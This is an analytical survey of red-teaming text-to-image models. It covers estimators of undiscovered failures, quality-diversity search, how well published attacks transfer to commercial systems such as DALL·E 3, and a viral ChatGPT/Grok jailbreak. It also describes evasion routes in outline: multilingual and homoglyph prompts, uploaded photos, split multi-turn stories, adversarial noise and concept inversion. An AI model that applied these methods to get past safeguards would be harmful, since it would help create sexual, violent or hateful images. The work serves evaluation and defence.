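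Mean similarity does not reflect how much a test found. When Li and colleagues varied the number of prompts they sampled from DREAM, the similarity hardly changed. The average similarity between pairs has the same expected value for 100 prompts as for 10,000 from the same source, though the larger sample will usually contain more kinds of prompts.

Finding a few prompts of a new kind barely changes the average either. Suppose a set of 1,000 prompts has an average similarity of 0.60, and ten are replaced with prompts of a new kind whose similarity to the rest is only 0.30. If the new prompts are as similar to one another as the old ones were, the average falls to 0.594. Those ten prompts would matter much more to a developer than such a small drop suggests.

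### Estimating what the search has not found

Ecologists face a similar problem when they catch insects in a rainforest, because they nearly always miss some species. They use the number of species they have seen only once or twice to estimate how much they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs.

The simplest method is the Good–Turing estimator. If $n$ successes include $f_1$ that are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is roughly

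$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If a tester has 200 successful prompts and ten of them are each the only one of their kind, about 5% of further successes should be of new kinds. This is because if any one of the 200 had been found last, it would have been of a new kind only if no other prompt in the sample was of that kind, which is true of ten.

The probabilities give the same result. If a success has probability $p_i$ of being kind $i$, and the draws are independent, then

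$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}, \qquad \Pr[\text{next kind is new}] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n.$$

The two sums differ only by a factor of $1-p_i$ in each term, which is close to 1 for rare kinds.

The 5% is a share of future successes, which could come from one unseen kind or a hundred. A related estimator, Chao1, estimates that the number of unseen kinds is at least about $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If the tester had found 40 kinds, five of them exactly twice, at least ten more would probably remain. The tester would then have found at most about 80% of the kinds, even though those kinds account for about 95% of successes.

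Software testers can use Good–Turing even when they have found no errors. As *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains, the first error would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of seeing new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of an error.

Small samples make these estimates rough. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which applies Good–Turing to language models' training data, gives a bound for $n$ independent draws. The missing share exceeds its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$. With 200 draws, the bound is about 14% for an excess of ten percentage points and 1% for fifteen, so it does not rule out a missing share well above 5%.

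The answer also depends on what counts as a kind. If every string is its own kind, 200 different prompts give an estimate of 100%. If the kinds are broad harm categories, each will probably appear more than once, which would make the estimate 0%. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a survey of attacks on language models, identified 2,521 groups of attacks in the literature, which filled only 401 of the 507 most detailed entries in its taxonomy. It describes its main categories as "design choices, not natural kinds".

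#### The limits of the sampler

Good–Turing estimates what the same search would find if it continued. DREAM suits this calculation better than most attacks because its trained writer can produce nearly independent prompts, provided the tester switches off the adjustment that discourages tokens the writer has already used often. But if the writer never mentions a farmhouse, the prompt about a saucer of milk has zero probability and adds nothing to either sum above. The estimate could then fall to 0% while that kind of failure remained undiscovered.

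Chin and colleagues ran FLIRT and ICER against ESD until each went 300 rounds without a new success. By then, FLIRT had succeeded on 47.85% of the 466 starting prompts and ICER on 60.94%. ICER therefore succeeded on at least 61 starting prompts that FLIRT did not, although a tester who had run only FLIRT might have concluded that there was little left to find.

Attacks that learn from feedback also break the assumption of independent draws. A novelty reward tends to raise $f_1$ by encouraging one-off prompts, while a search that copies its best prompts lowers it. Böhme tested several estimators on AFL, a fuzzer that also adapts to its earlier results, using six programs and 8.2 months of total running time. The estimates became more accurate as testing continued, despite the bias. That is encouraging, but sorting prompts into kinds requires judgement, whereas software can identify exactly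 which path an input took through a program.

#### Two teams and their overlap

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two independent searches. Suppose team A finds 40 kinds of failure, team B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Team B found 12 of team A's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all kinds, its 30 discoveries imply a total of 100. In general,

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A n_B}{m},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers found by each team and $m$ is the overlap. Together the teams have found 58 kinds, which leaves about 42.

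*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes this method for software flaws. A code-review team leaves the flaws it finds in place, and the method measures what share of them a second team rediscovers. The paper also mentions a variant in which developers plant flaws and measure how many the testers find. A tester of image models could do something similar by training a few harmless hidden associations into a copy of the model.

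If both teams tend to find the same easy failures, the estimate will be too low. Suppose a system has 100 kinds of failure, but neither team's methods can reach 50 of them. Each team independently finds 60% of the other 50, or 30 kinds, and on average 18 of these are found by both. The formula gives $30 \times 30 / 18 = 50$, which is the number of kinds the teams can reach, but only half the true total.

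Automated attacks on image models are likely to have this problem. Two teams that use the same judge will both miss the failures it consistently fails to detect, and two that start from I2P will share its subjects. A human team and an automated one would make a better pair if they agreed on what counts as one kind of failure. But if the teams divided the subjects between them, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

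No published work appears to use Good–Turing or capture–recapture to estimate the undiscovered failures of a text-to-image model. Neither method needs a new attack. ICER's strategy labels are the kind of data Good–Turing requires, but the estimate would apply only to strategies that ICER can reach.

### Filling a grid chosen in advance

Quality-diversity search avoids the problem of an unknown total by fixing the total at the start. In MAP-Elites, the usual method, the tester draws up a grid, for example with harm categories as rows and attack strategies as columns. The program picks a prompt from the grid, alters it, tests the new version and works out which cell it belongs in. The program keeps the new prompt if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring prompt. A strong attack in one cell therefore can't replace weaker attacks in other cells, and the empty cells show the tester where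 to look next.

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applied this method to language models. Wang and colleagues later used a grid of 154 cells, combining 14 risk categories with 11 attack styles, and defined coverage as the share of cells that contain a prompt. This measures coverage only of the combinations on the tester's list. A cell counts as covered even if its prompt leads to a harmless reply. A separate score, the sum of the prompts' toxicity scores, reflects how well the attacks work.

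A preset grid can also hide new discoveries. Wang and colleagues had a language model assign each prompt to one of the 11 styles, with no "other" option. A prompt in a twelfth style would have gone into the nearest existing cell, where it would have added nothing to coverage and a higher-scoring prompt might have replaced it.

Later work on language models makes different compromises. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels each cell with a strategy and an encoding. Developers can easily see what kind of attack worked, but the range of possible attacks is smaller. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) forms groups from the prompts themselves instead of using a grid. New groups can emerge during the search, but there is no fixed total for calculating a percentage.

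No published study appears to have used a quality-diversity archive on image models. The closest equivalent may be Seed2Harvest, the method in *From Seed to Harvest*, whose four harm categories and seven strategies make 28 combinations. But it asks language models for a set number of variations on each human prompt and does not keep searching the combinations where those variations fail.

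## Do results on open models hold for commercial systems?

Researchers developed most of the attacks described so far on open versions of Stable Diffusion, where they could generate tens of thousands of images cheaply and the model didn't change during a test. Most people use commercial systems, which have several layers of safeguards that outsiders can't inspect. Some papers report that their attacks succeed on these systems too, at rates of up to 86%. But when Kharlapenko and colleagues retested a range of earlier attacks in September 2026, hardly any got prohibited images from DALL·E 3.

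### High published rates

The 86% figure is for FGPI, which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration*. FGPI uses one vision-language model as the attacker. In each round, the model receives the latest picture and automated detectors' verdicts on both the prompt and the picture. It then generates an explanation of what fell short, instructions for a better prompt, and a new prompt that follows them. The researchers fine-tuned the model on more than 6,000 example conversations, which they built from prompts in Adversarial Nibbler and two other collections.

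On DALL·E 3, FGPI succeeded in 120 of 140 runs after three rounds, or 85.71%. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has no commercial safeguards, the rate after three rounds was lower, at 79.5%. Splitting the runs by type of harm helps to explain this odd result:

| Harm | Stable Diffusion 1.5, after three rounds | DALL·E 3, starting prompts only | DALL·E 3, after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 90% | 25% | 30% |
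| Six other harms | 78% | 62% | 95% |
| All seven | 79.5% | 56.4% | 85.7% |

For sexual content, DALL·E 3's safeguards made a large difference. The starting prompts alone succeeded in 5 of 20 runs, and three rounds of rewriting added only one more success. For the other harms, such as hate, violence and illegal activity, DALL·E 3 produced more flagged pictures than the open model. It may draw detailed descriptions more faithfully, or the detectors may flag grim scenes that OpenAI's rules allow. In either case, the overall rate is a poor guide to results on sexual content, the subject on which most attacks are compared.

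RPG-RT has a lower published rate on DALL·E 3, 31.33%. Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, tested it on nineteen image systems and three commercial services. They argue that earlier attacks do badly on commercial services because each service has different, undisclosed defences. RPG-RT therefore learns about each target from scratch. A language model alters prompts and sends them to the target, a set of rules determines which results are preferable, and the language model is fine-tuned on those preferences. According to Kharlapenko and colleagues, the DALL·E 3 evaluation used ten hand-picked, unpublished prompts.

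Li and colleagues present case studies in which DREAM's prompts transferred to four commercial platforms with unknown safeguards. Case studies can show that some prompts work on a platform, but not how many do.

### The retest

Before attacking DALL·E 3, Kharlapenko and colleagues checked that they could reproduce three attacks on open models: SneakyPrompt, which replaces the words that trigger a filter; PGJ (2024), which has a language model rewrite the request; and MACPrompt (2026), which mixes fragments of several languages. SDXL in the table is a larger version of Stable Diffusion.

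| Attack | Open model | Published success rate | Reproduced success rate | Human-verified success on DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Safe Latent Diffusion, strong setting | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| PGJ | SDXL | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| MACPrompt | Safe Latent Diffusion, strong setting | 96% | 92% | 0% |

The reproduced rates are very close to the published ones, so faulty copies of the attacks probably didn't cause the zeros. A stricter judge accounts for much of the fall in other attacks' rates, but it can't explain the zeros, because all three attacks also scored zero on DALL·E 3 with their own judges.

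SneakyPrompt's test set contains about 200 explicit prompts. If the researchers ran all of them and the results were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the true success rate for such prompts.

Only 1.7% of RPG-RT's images counted as unsafe, even with the stricter automated judge supplying the reward. RPG-RT depends heavily on its starting prompts, and the test used 33 of its published ones in place of the ten unpublished ones, so weaker starting prompts could explain part of the fall from 31.33%.

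Kharlapenko and colleagues tested DREAM using 2,048 prompts released by Li and colleagues. Half came from a prompt-writing model trained against a text filter and half from one trained against an image filter. An automated judge counted 0.8% as successes on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2. This is consistent with the case studies, because 0.8% is about 16 prompts, more than enough to illustrate a failure on one platform. But a large collection can work well on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and still be a poor test of GPT-Image-2.

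The result is also weak evidence of how well DREAM could perform if trained directly on DALL·E 3. This is possible in principle, but a training run uses roughly 20,000 images, which would be slow and expensive to get from a commercial service.

FGPI's 85.71% remains largely untested. Kharlapenko and colleagues report results for their imitation of FGPI only on FLUX.2, an open model, behind a filter. Those results cast doubt on the original judges and on how well the attack works against stricter filtering, but nobody has shown that FGPI fails on DALL·E 3. The fairest published figure for comparing FGPI with other attacks on nudity is its 30% for sexual content, which comes from only 20 runs.

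### One image model, two thresholds

Commercial systems differ from open ones in many ways, so when a result fails to transfer, we can't tell which difference was responsible. Kharlapenko and colleagues isolated the effect of moderation by putting OpenAI's moderation service around FLUX.2 without changing the image model. The service scores content for how likely it is to be sexual, and the tester chooses the score at which it blocks. They used a lenient threshold of 0.85 and a strict one of 0.05.

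Two attacks learned to write prompts under one setting and then faced the same setting or the other. These were the shares of images that the automated judge counted as unsafe:

| Attack | Trained and tested on lenient | Trained on lenient, tested on strict | Trained and tested on strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGPI-style, original reward | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| FGPI-style, calibrated reward | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
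| Curiosity-driven, calibrated reward | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |

An untrained language model scored 2.5% on the lenient setting, so training with a good reward had improved both attacks several-fold. All of that improvement disappeared when the threshold changed, because the filter now blocked the images, although the image model could still generate them.

The strict system gave the attacks little to learn from. While collecting examples for the FGPI-style attack, the researchers got 51 unsafe images from 1,444 calls to the lenient system, but only 3 from 1,550 calls to the strict one.

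The zeros show a severe drop, but they don't rule out an attack that works once in a few hundred images. The FGPI-style test used 75 prompts with five rewrites each, or about 375 images. Tightening the filter had cut the yield of unsafe images about eighteenfold during data collection. If it cut the attack's 8.3% rate by the same factor, the true rate on the strict setting would be about 0.46%, and a test of 375 images would still find no successes about 18% of the time.

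RISE still got past the filter on the same strict setting with 4.75% of its prompts, averaged over three runs. This rate isn't directly comparable with those in the table because it allows three images per prompt. But even if each successful prompt gave only one unsafe image, about 1.6% of RISE's images would have been unsafe.

How well the strict setting represents a commercial system is a matter of judgement. Kharlapenko and colleagues chose it partly because earlier trained attacks lose their signal there, as they do on commercial services. But two systems can defeat the same attacks for different reasons, and one of the paper's results suggests that the strict system and DALL·E 3 do differ. Training a private language model on RISE's earlier attempts raised its success on the strict FLUX.2 system from 3.9% to 6.8%. On DALL·E 3, the trained version scored 5.4% and the untrained one 6.2%,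 so what the model learned from the open system evidently did not help there.

### What another attack found

RISE did get prohibited images from the commercial systems. Kharlapenko and colleagues let it develop strategies over 2,500 calls to each system, then used the best five for another 1,500 calls. People checked the nudity results from the second stage and confirmed success for 13.3% of prompts on DALL·E 3, 9.5% on Google's Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% on GPT-Image-2 at its default moderation setting. As before, each prompt had three tries.

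SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt got no explicit nudity from DALL·E 3, but RISE got it from more than one in eight of its prompts. A tester who ran only the first three attacks would have missed this. Those three results are also not fully independent, because all three attacks drew on the same set of about 200 explicit prompts. If a provider has learned to block open requests and their close variants, three ways of disguising such requests may all fail for the same reason.

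RISE's rate of 3.3% on GPT-Image-2 means about 16 working prompts out of 500. If the prompts were independent, the 95% range would be about 2% to 5%. That range covers only what RISE's search would find. A method with other strategies could score much higher, just as RISE outscored SneakyPrompt.

The systems also rank differently on other harms:

| Harm | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
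| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

People confirmed the nudity figures and the 0.9% for self-injury on DALL·E 3. The researchers estimated the others by multiplying the automated judge's success rate by the share of its flags that people agreed with in a sample. Some of those samples were small, and a single person labelled those for hate and suicide on the two newer systems. The two lowest figures for DALL·E 3, for violence and self-injury, came from a different prompt-writing model.

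Even with generous allowance for error, how well a commercial system resists attacks seems to depend on the type of content. GPT-Image-2 looks about four times as resistant as DALL·E 3 on nudity, but the two are nearly equal on hate, and DALL·E 3 seems to do better on graphic violence. Nano Banana 2 resisted nudity better than DALL·E 3 but failed on nearly half the self-injury prompts. Most attack papers compare methods on sexual content because people agree about it more readily, and providers may have worked hardest on it. FGPI's results on DALL·E 3 are consistent with this pattern.

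### How far to trust the retest

Kharlapenko and colleagues call their reproductions "best effort", and much of the material they needed was missing. PGJ's original prompts are not public, and the GPT-4 model that rewrote them now refuses to, so the researchers used an uncensored open model instead. They rebuilt MACPrompt and FGPI from their published descriptions, although Xu and colleagues state that FGPI's code and data are available online. They had to supply their own starting prompts for JANUS, another 2026 attack, which failed on DALL·E 3 with all three sets they tried.

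Any one of these failures could have occurred because the retest lacked something the original method used. That explanation is less plausible for SneakyPrompt, because the researchers ran its official code on its own prompts. For methods that depend on carefully chosen starting prompts, the retest may understate what the original team could achieve. That dependence is a weakness in a testing method, since a developer testing a new system won't have prompts that are known to work on it.

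RISE's successes are harder to check than the other attacks' failures. Kharlapenko and colleagues are withholding the strategies, final prompts and unsafe images, but plan to release their code and some of the judge's criteria. Another team could then rerun the search, but couldn't confirm that the original prompts worked.

All four of RISE's authors work for White Circle, which also has a private uncensored language model. The paper describes that model's training as internal technology. The company may benefit if older attacks look obsolete and its own method looks effective. But the paper also reports results that don't favor the company. A better reward improved all three rival trained attacks, and training the private model brought no gain on DALL·E 3.

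Commercial safeguards can also change during a study. In the FLUX.2 experiment, changing one hidden number cut an attack's measured success from 13% to zero. If OpenAI tightened a threshold between an attack's original test and the retest, the attack would look as though it had never worked. MACPrompt dates only from 2026, but a single update since its original test could explain its failure.

The choice of systems also limits the results. The study leaves out Midjourney because it has no public API suitable for controlled tests. Most of the comparison relies on DALL·E 3, which dates from 2023. The researchers chose it because earlier papers had reported results on it, so the best evidence about which attacks transfer comes from one of the oldest commercial systems in the study.

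### A viral prompt and its patch

In spring 2026, ChatGPT users were sharing a prompt that produced uncanny pictures. Mindgard, a British company that sells red-teaming services, tested it in early May and found that changing a word or two produced much worse images. According to Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, published that July, these included realistic images of torture and sexual abuse. The request named no violent or sexual subject and left the content to the model, though Mindgard says it also told the model that its restrictions no longer applied.

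An open-ended request is hard for a prompt filter to catch because the text contains no forbidden subject. OpenAI also checks each finished picture, but the security company Malwarebytes points out that neither check stopped the altered prompt. A month before Mindgard's test, OpenAI had reported a 0.9% failure rate on its own adversarial prompts, but that result could not rule out a serious failure on a prompt outside that set.

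The BBC investigated the case in June. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that it had introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". When Mindgard tested ChatGPT again, a minor variation of the prompt still worked. Mindgard concluded that OpenAI had probably added a simple classifier without changing the model's underlying tendencies. That is a reasonable guess, but Mindgard can't see OpenAI's safeguards, and a broader fix that missed some variations would look the same from outside.

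Patches that block only known prompts complicate later tests. Suppose a provider forbids balloons, and users discover that "draw whatever this party is missing" produces them. The provider blocks that sentence, but "add what the party still needs" still works. Anyone who retests the system with the published sentence will measure a success rate of zero, although the weakness remains. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that providers often patch human-written prompts that used to work, so some of the zeros in their retest may reflect such patches. Their own results could become outdated in the same way, because they are sharing their findings with the affected companies.

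This was Mindgard's second such finding in ChatGPT in a few months. *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) reports a different technique, which produced sexualised images of invented and real people. Mindgard discovered it on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February.

The viral prompt and its variations also worked on other companies' models, including Grok, from SpaceXAI. Grok's pictures were more stylised than ChatGPT's and looked more like horror films and men's magazines than crime-scene photographs, so the same prompt exposed different kinds of unsafe output on different systems. An open-ended request may transfer well because it doesn't depend on how a particular text encoder handles particular words. However, Mindgard gives no success rates, so its prompt can't be compared with DREAM's or RISE's.

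Axios could not reproduce the Grok finding. Its article *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly refused the prompt in the outlet's own tests, although Mindgard had supplied a video of it working the previous weekend. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts could be true. If the prompt worked one time in ten, for example, five attempts would all fail 59% of the time.

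## Which inputs and harms does prompt testing leave out?

Most of the tests described so far send a system one English text and look for nudity or violence in the resulting picture. But users can also write in other languages, upload photographs and carry on a conversation for several turns. People who download a model can change almost anything about how it runs. Some of these gaps therefore matter mainly for open models:

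| What a user can change | On a closed service | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
| The language or script of the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Pictures and earlier messages sent with the prompt | If the service accepts them | If the model accepts them |
| The exact starting noise | No, though some services let users pick a random seed | Yes |
| The embedding that enters the image network | No | Yes |
| The weights | No, unless the service offers fine-tuning | Yes |

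### Other languages and scripts

A model can look safe in another language because it doesn't understand that language. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, translated 30 long, unsafe prompts into Chinese and ran them on seven open models with the external safeguards switched off. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced unsafe pictures 28% of the time in English but never in Chinese, because its pictures were damaged or unrelated to the prompts. The test also included multimodal language models, which handle text and images in one system and could understand the Chinese prompts. One, Janus Pro, still produced unsafe pictures about 20% of the time in Chinese, down from 61% in English.

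Poor comprehension can also lower a model's failure rate in English. On 50 complicated prompts from 4chan, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures 80% of the time, and almost as often when the researchers replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones. The automated judge counted nearly all the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe. A model that understood the prompts better could therefore fail more often, even if its safeguards were no worse.

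GPT-Image-2, a commercial system that reads both English and Chinese well, had weaker safeguards in Chinese. In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for hateful scenes in which animals or a toy character stood in for an ethnic or religious group. GPT-Image-2 returned a picture for 55.8% of the English prompts and 77.3% of the Chinese ones, and annotators judged every picture hateful. The other seven models refused so rarely in either language that there was little room for a difference. The test used only 35 scenes, so the exact gap might not hold for other requests, but testing only in English would have missed it.

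Many people mix languages within a sentence. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India to collect about 26,000 examples of harmful pictures and their prompts. They ran the mixed-language prompts and English translations of them through two text filters. Of the prompts that the ShieldGemma filter flagged in English, about 39% passed in their original mixed-language form.

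That figure overstates the difference, because ShieldGemma also flagged some prompts only in their mixed-language form. Overall, it flagged 5.5% of the English versions and 4.9% of the originals. The second filter, Perspective API, flagged 20.9% and 20.6%. Mixing languages made the filters less consistent but hardly changed how many prompts they flagged. One prompt was flagged when it asked for a man holding "igiya" but not when it used the English translation, "rope". Inconsistency can still help an attacker, who can try several versions and keep the one that passes. The comparison covered only the filters, so it doesn't show how many of the missed prompts would have produced harmful pictures.

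In *MacPrompt*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of search by combining fragments of translated words into new words. They report success rates of up to 92% for sexual content on open models, but when Kharlapenko and colleagues retested the attack on DALL·E 3, it produced no explicit nudity.

Changing a single character can also affect the picture. Several scripts have letters that look like Latin ones, so someone could replace an "o" in "a photo of a house" without a reader noticing. But the text encoder receives different tokens, which it may associate with a particular culture. According to *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022), non-Latin characters can easily trigger cultural biases this way, including ethnic stereotypes. A service could convert look-alikes to Latin letters before encoding a prompt, but it would have to avoid changing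 text actually written in Greek or Cyrillic.

### Uploaded photographs and conversations

From late December 2025 into January 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in AI system, Grok, to edit photographs of other people. Grok produced sexualised pictures of real women without their consent, and sometimes of children. Many of the requests were short and plainly worded, so users didn't need an elaborate search to find them. In mid-January, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

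A text-only dataset could not have revealed this failure, because it depends on an uploaded photograph. An ordinary image judge might miss it too. A picture of a woman in a bikini is harmless in a swimwear advertisement that she agreed to appear in, but abusive if someone made it from a stranger's photograph. Telling the two apart requires information about where the picture came from and whether the woman consented.

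Users can also put part of a request in an uploaded picture, which leaves less for a text filter to detect. Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2025, *MPDA*) tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and three commercial services, including Midjourney, and report that an average of 93% of requests got past the safeguards. The share that produced prohibited pictures may be lower.

Results for text prompts are a poor guide to results for editing. Chu and colleagues also had models replace the people in hateful pictures with animals or the toy character, and then change the characters' poses in a second turn. These were the shares of requests that produced a hateful picture:

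| Model | Text prompt | Edit | Two-turn conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 66.6% | 68.0% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 97.2% | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.6% | 79.8% | 78.4% |

GPT-Image-2 failed most often in conversations, while both Gemini models failed most often on text prompts. The text prompts described scenes from 4chan and the edits used pictures from Wikimedia Commons, so the difference in source material may explain part of this pattern.

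Pictures that are acceptable on their own can also be harmful together when they appear in the same conversation. Suppose a provider forbids stories about balloons bursting. One picture shows a girl holding a balloon beside a rose bush, and the next shows her crying with only a string in her hand. Neither picture shows the balloon bursting, but someone who sees both will understand that it did.

Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, divided 55 hateful stories into two to five ordinary-looking scenes each. They ran every story in two languages and three visual styles, three times on each of five commercial models. The 4,950 attempts produced 4,717 complete sets of pictures. Annotators found that more than 80% of the completed sets from every model conveyed the intended story, including 99.0% of those from GPT-Image-2. Newer models tended to convey the story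 more often than older ones, and the researchers suggest that better instruction-following and more consistent characters can widen the safety gap.

If every picture is acceptable by itself, none of the prompts belongs to the unsafe set as defined earlier. To include these failures, testers would have to treat a whole conversation as one input. If $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of single prompts, a conversation of $k$ turns is a member of $\mathcal{X}^k$. Even 1,000 harmless prompts can form a billion three-turn conversations, so testing each prompt separately covers very little of what users could do with them.

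Safeguards that check one picture at a time have the same weakness. Q16 detected 34.9% of the hateful stories, and LlavaGuard detected none. A detector given all the prompts in the conversation so far caught 97.3% and wrongly flagged 1.8% of closely matched harmless stories. The service therefore had enough information to recognise most of these stories, although an attacker who knew about the detector might write less obvious ones.

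### Starting noise, embeddings and weights

Testers usually draw the starting noise at random, but they can also search for noise that causes failures. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* presents SAGE, which searches prompts and noise with the help of image classifiers, after which people check the failures. On five models, it revealed four kinds of failure:

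- natural-sounding prompts that gave the wrong picture
- noise that gave distorted pictures whatever the prompt was
- noise that gave natural-looking pictures unrelated to the prompt
- an added embedding that made a chosen object appear

SAGE searched for wrong images, not specifically unsafe ones. But if noise can make a model ignore its prompt, a harmless prompt could in principle produce an unsafe image, and a filter that checks only the text could not detect that risk.

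Ordinary users may rarely encounter such noise. Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts a standard picture from 16,384 random numbers, and a search can adjust all of them to reach a combination that random sampling would almost never produce. The developer of a closed service can estimate the risk by drawing noise at random and counting the failures. With an open model, rarity offers less protection, because anyone who finds harmful noise can save and share it.

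#### Concept inversion

SAGE's added embedding is a list of numbers that enters the model in place of a token's embedding. It doesn't have to match any real token, so it may be impossible to type as a prompt. Concept inversion uses such an embedding to test whether a model can still draw something after erasure.

Suppose a developer has erased parachutes from a model. The tester collects some photographs of parachutes, adds noise to their latents, and looks for an embedding $v$ that helps the erased model predict the noise:

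$$v^* = \arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}_{z,\epsilon,t}\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, v, t)\right\|^2.$$

Here $z$ is the latent of a photograph, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, and $\epsilon_{\theta'}$ is the erased network's estimate of the noise. The erased weights $\theta'$ stay fixed, and only $v$ changes. The tester then uses the result, $v^*$, in a prompt as if it were a word for "parachute". UnlearnDiffAtk has a similar goal but can use only real tokens.

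Since 2023, researchers have used concept inversion to recover objects, artistic styles and nudity from models treated with several erasure methods, including ESD. Concept inversion learns an embedding, which can take values that no token has, while a text search can combine only real tokens. A model may therefore still be able to draw a concept that a text search fails to recover.

Successful concept inversion isn't conclusive either, because the embedding can carry information from the tester's photographs. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the embedding has 768 numbers, or more than 12,000 bits at 16-bit precision, compared with fewer than 47 bits for UnlearnDiffAtk's three tokens. People also use the underlying technique, textual inversion, to make a model depict objects it wasn't trained on, such as a particular toy. A good control would repeat the procedure on a model trained without images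 of parachutes. If parachutes were much easier to recover from the erased model than from the control, that would be strong evidence that the erased model had retained some information about them.

Users can't enter an embedding on a closed service that accepts only text, so its developer mainly needs to know whether any text, or combination of text and noise, can still produce the concept. The developer of an open model also has to assume that people will use and share learned embeddings.

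#### Changed weights

People with the weights can also train the model further. If erasure has suppressed the concept of a parachute, a relatively short training run on pictures of parachutes may restore it, and users can then share the altered model as an ordinary file. Tests of the original release don't show how these altered versions will behave. Before release, a developer can at least measure how many pictures and training steps it takes to restore an erased concept.

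Prompt testing on an original model does not measure the risk from altered versions, which offenders already use to produce abuse images. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes people training widely available models on abuse material or on pictures of a particular child. It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds and removes such material, discovered a web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims.

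### Harms that are hard to detect

Most attack papers measure nudity and violence, for which there are established detectors. Hateful pictures are harder, especially when they contain no people. Chu and colleagues gave five detectors 4,370 hateful pictures of animals and toy characters:

| Detector | Hateful pictures detected |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 67.7% |
| Q16 | 57.0% |
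| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% |
| LlavaGuard | 28.0% |

All five missed 10.4% of the pictures. Two commercial moderation services flagged none of 30 hateful pictures of people in a preliminary test.

The misses were partly systematic. LlavaGuard detected 40.5% of pictures with the toy character but only 20.3% of those with cats, so an automated search that used it as a judge would tend to neglect the cats. Once researchers knew about the problem, they could reduce it considerably by turning the characters back into people before classifying the picture. This method reached an F1 score of 0.962, compared with 0.864 for the best existing detector. Hate symbols present a similar difficulty, as Qu and colleagues found with neo-Nazi tattoos.

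Some stereotypes show up only across many pictures. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reports an experiment with ten sexual prompts that didn't mention gender. Annotators identified the people in the pictures as female 80% of the time for a model called Bagel but 18% of the time for Janus Pro. An attack success rate doesn't measure how often a model draws women, so testers have to check that separately.

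Other harms depend on local customs that the testers may not share. Participants in *Going PLACES* objected to pictures of people wearing sandals in a temple and of Indian children shaking their elders' hands instead of touching their feet. Some participants in Nigeria considered a picture of a cat's eye harmful because of its association with witchcraft. A nudity detector would flag none of these pictures. A provider might reasonably treat some of them as factual errors or as pictures the user is entitled to request, rather than as safety failures.

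Deception is difficult to judge from the picture alone. A photorealistic picture of a hot-air balloon crashed into a town hall might be a harmless film illustration, or it might cause panic if someone posted it as news. Whether it is deceptive depends on what happened in the town and how the person presents the picture. Detectors of AI-generated pictures can help, but Leng and colleagues found that pictures from multimodal language models were harder to identify than those from diffusion models. Retraining helped the detectors identify pictures from the models used for retraining, but helped much less with other models.

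### Images that testers may not make

Prompt testing also has a gap around child sexual abuse material, because testing for it directly can be a crime. A successful test would create an illegal image, and storing or sharing it for review could be a further offence. Leng and colleagues left out nine of the 64 hateful stories they collected for their experiment on conversations because those nine sexualised minors.

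This omission does not indicate how common the problem is. The IWF found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

Creating, possessing or distributing such images, including AI-generated ones, was already illegal in Britain. The government told the House of Lords on 27 November 2025 that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they tested whether models could produce them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The government proposed a legal defence for authorised testers, which would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

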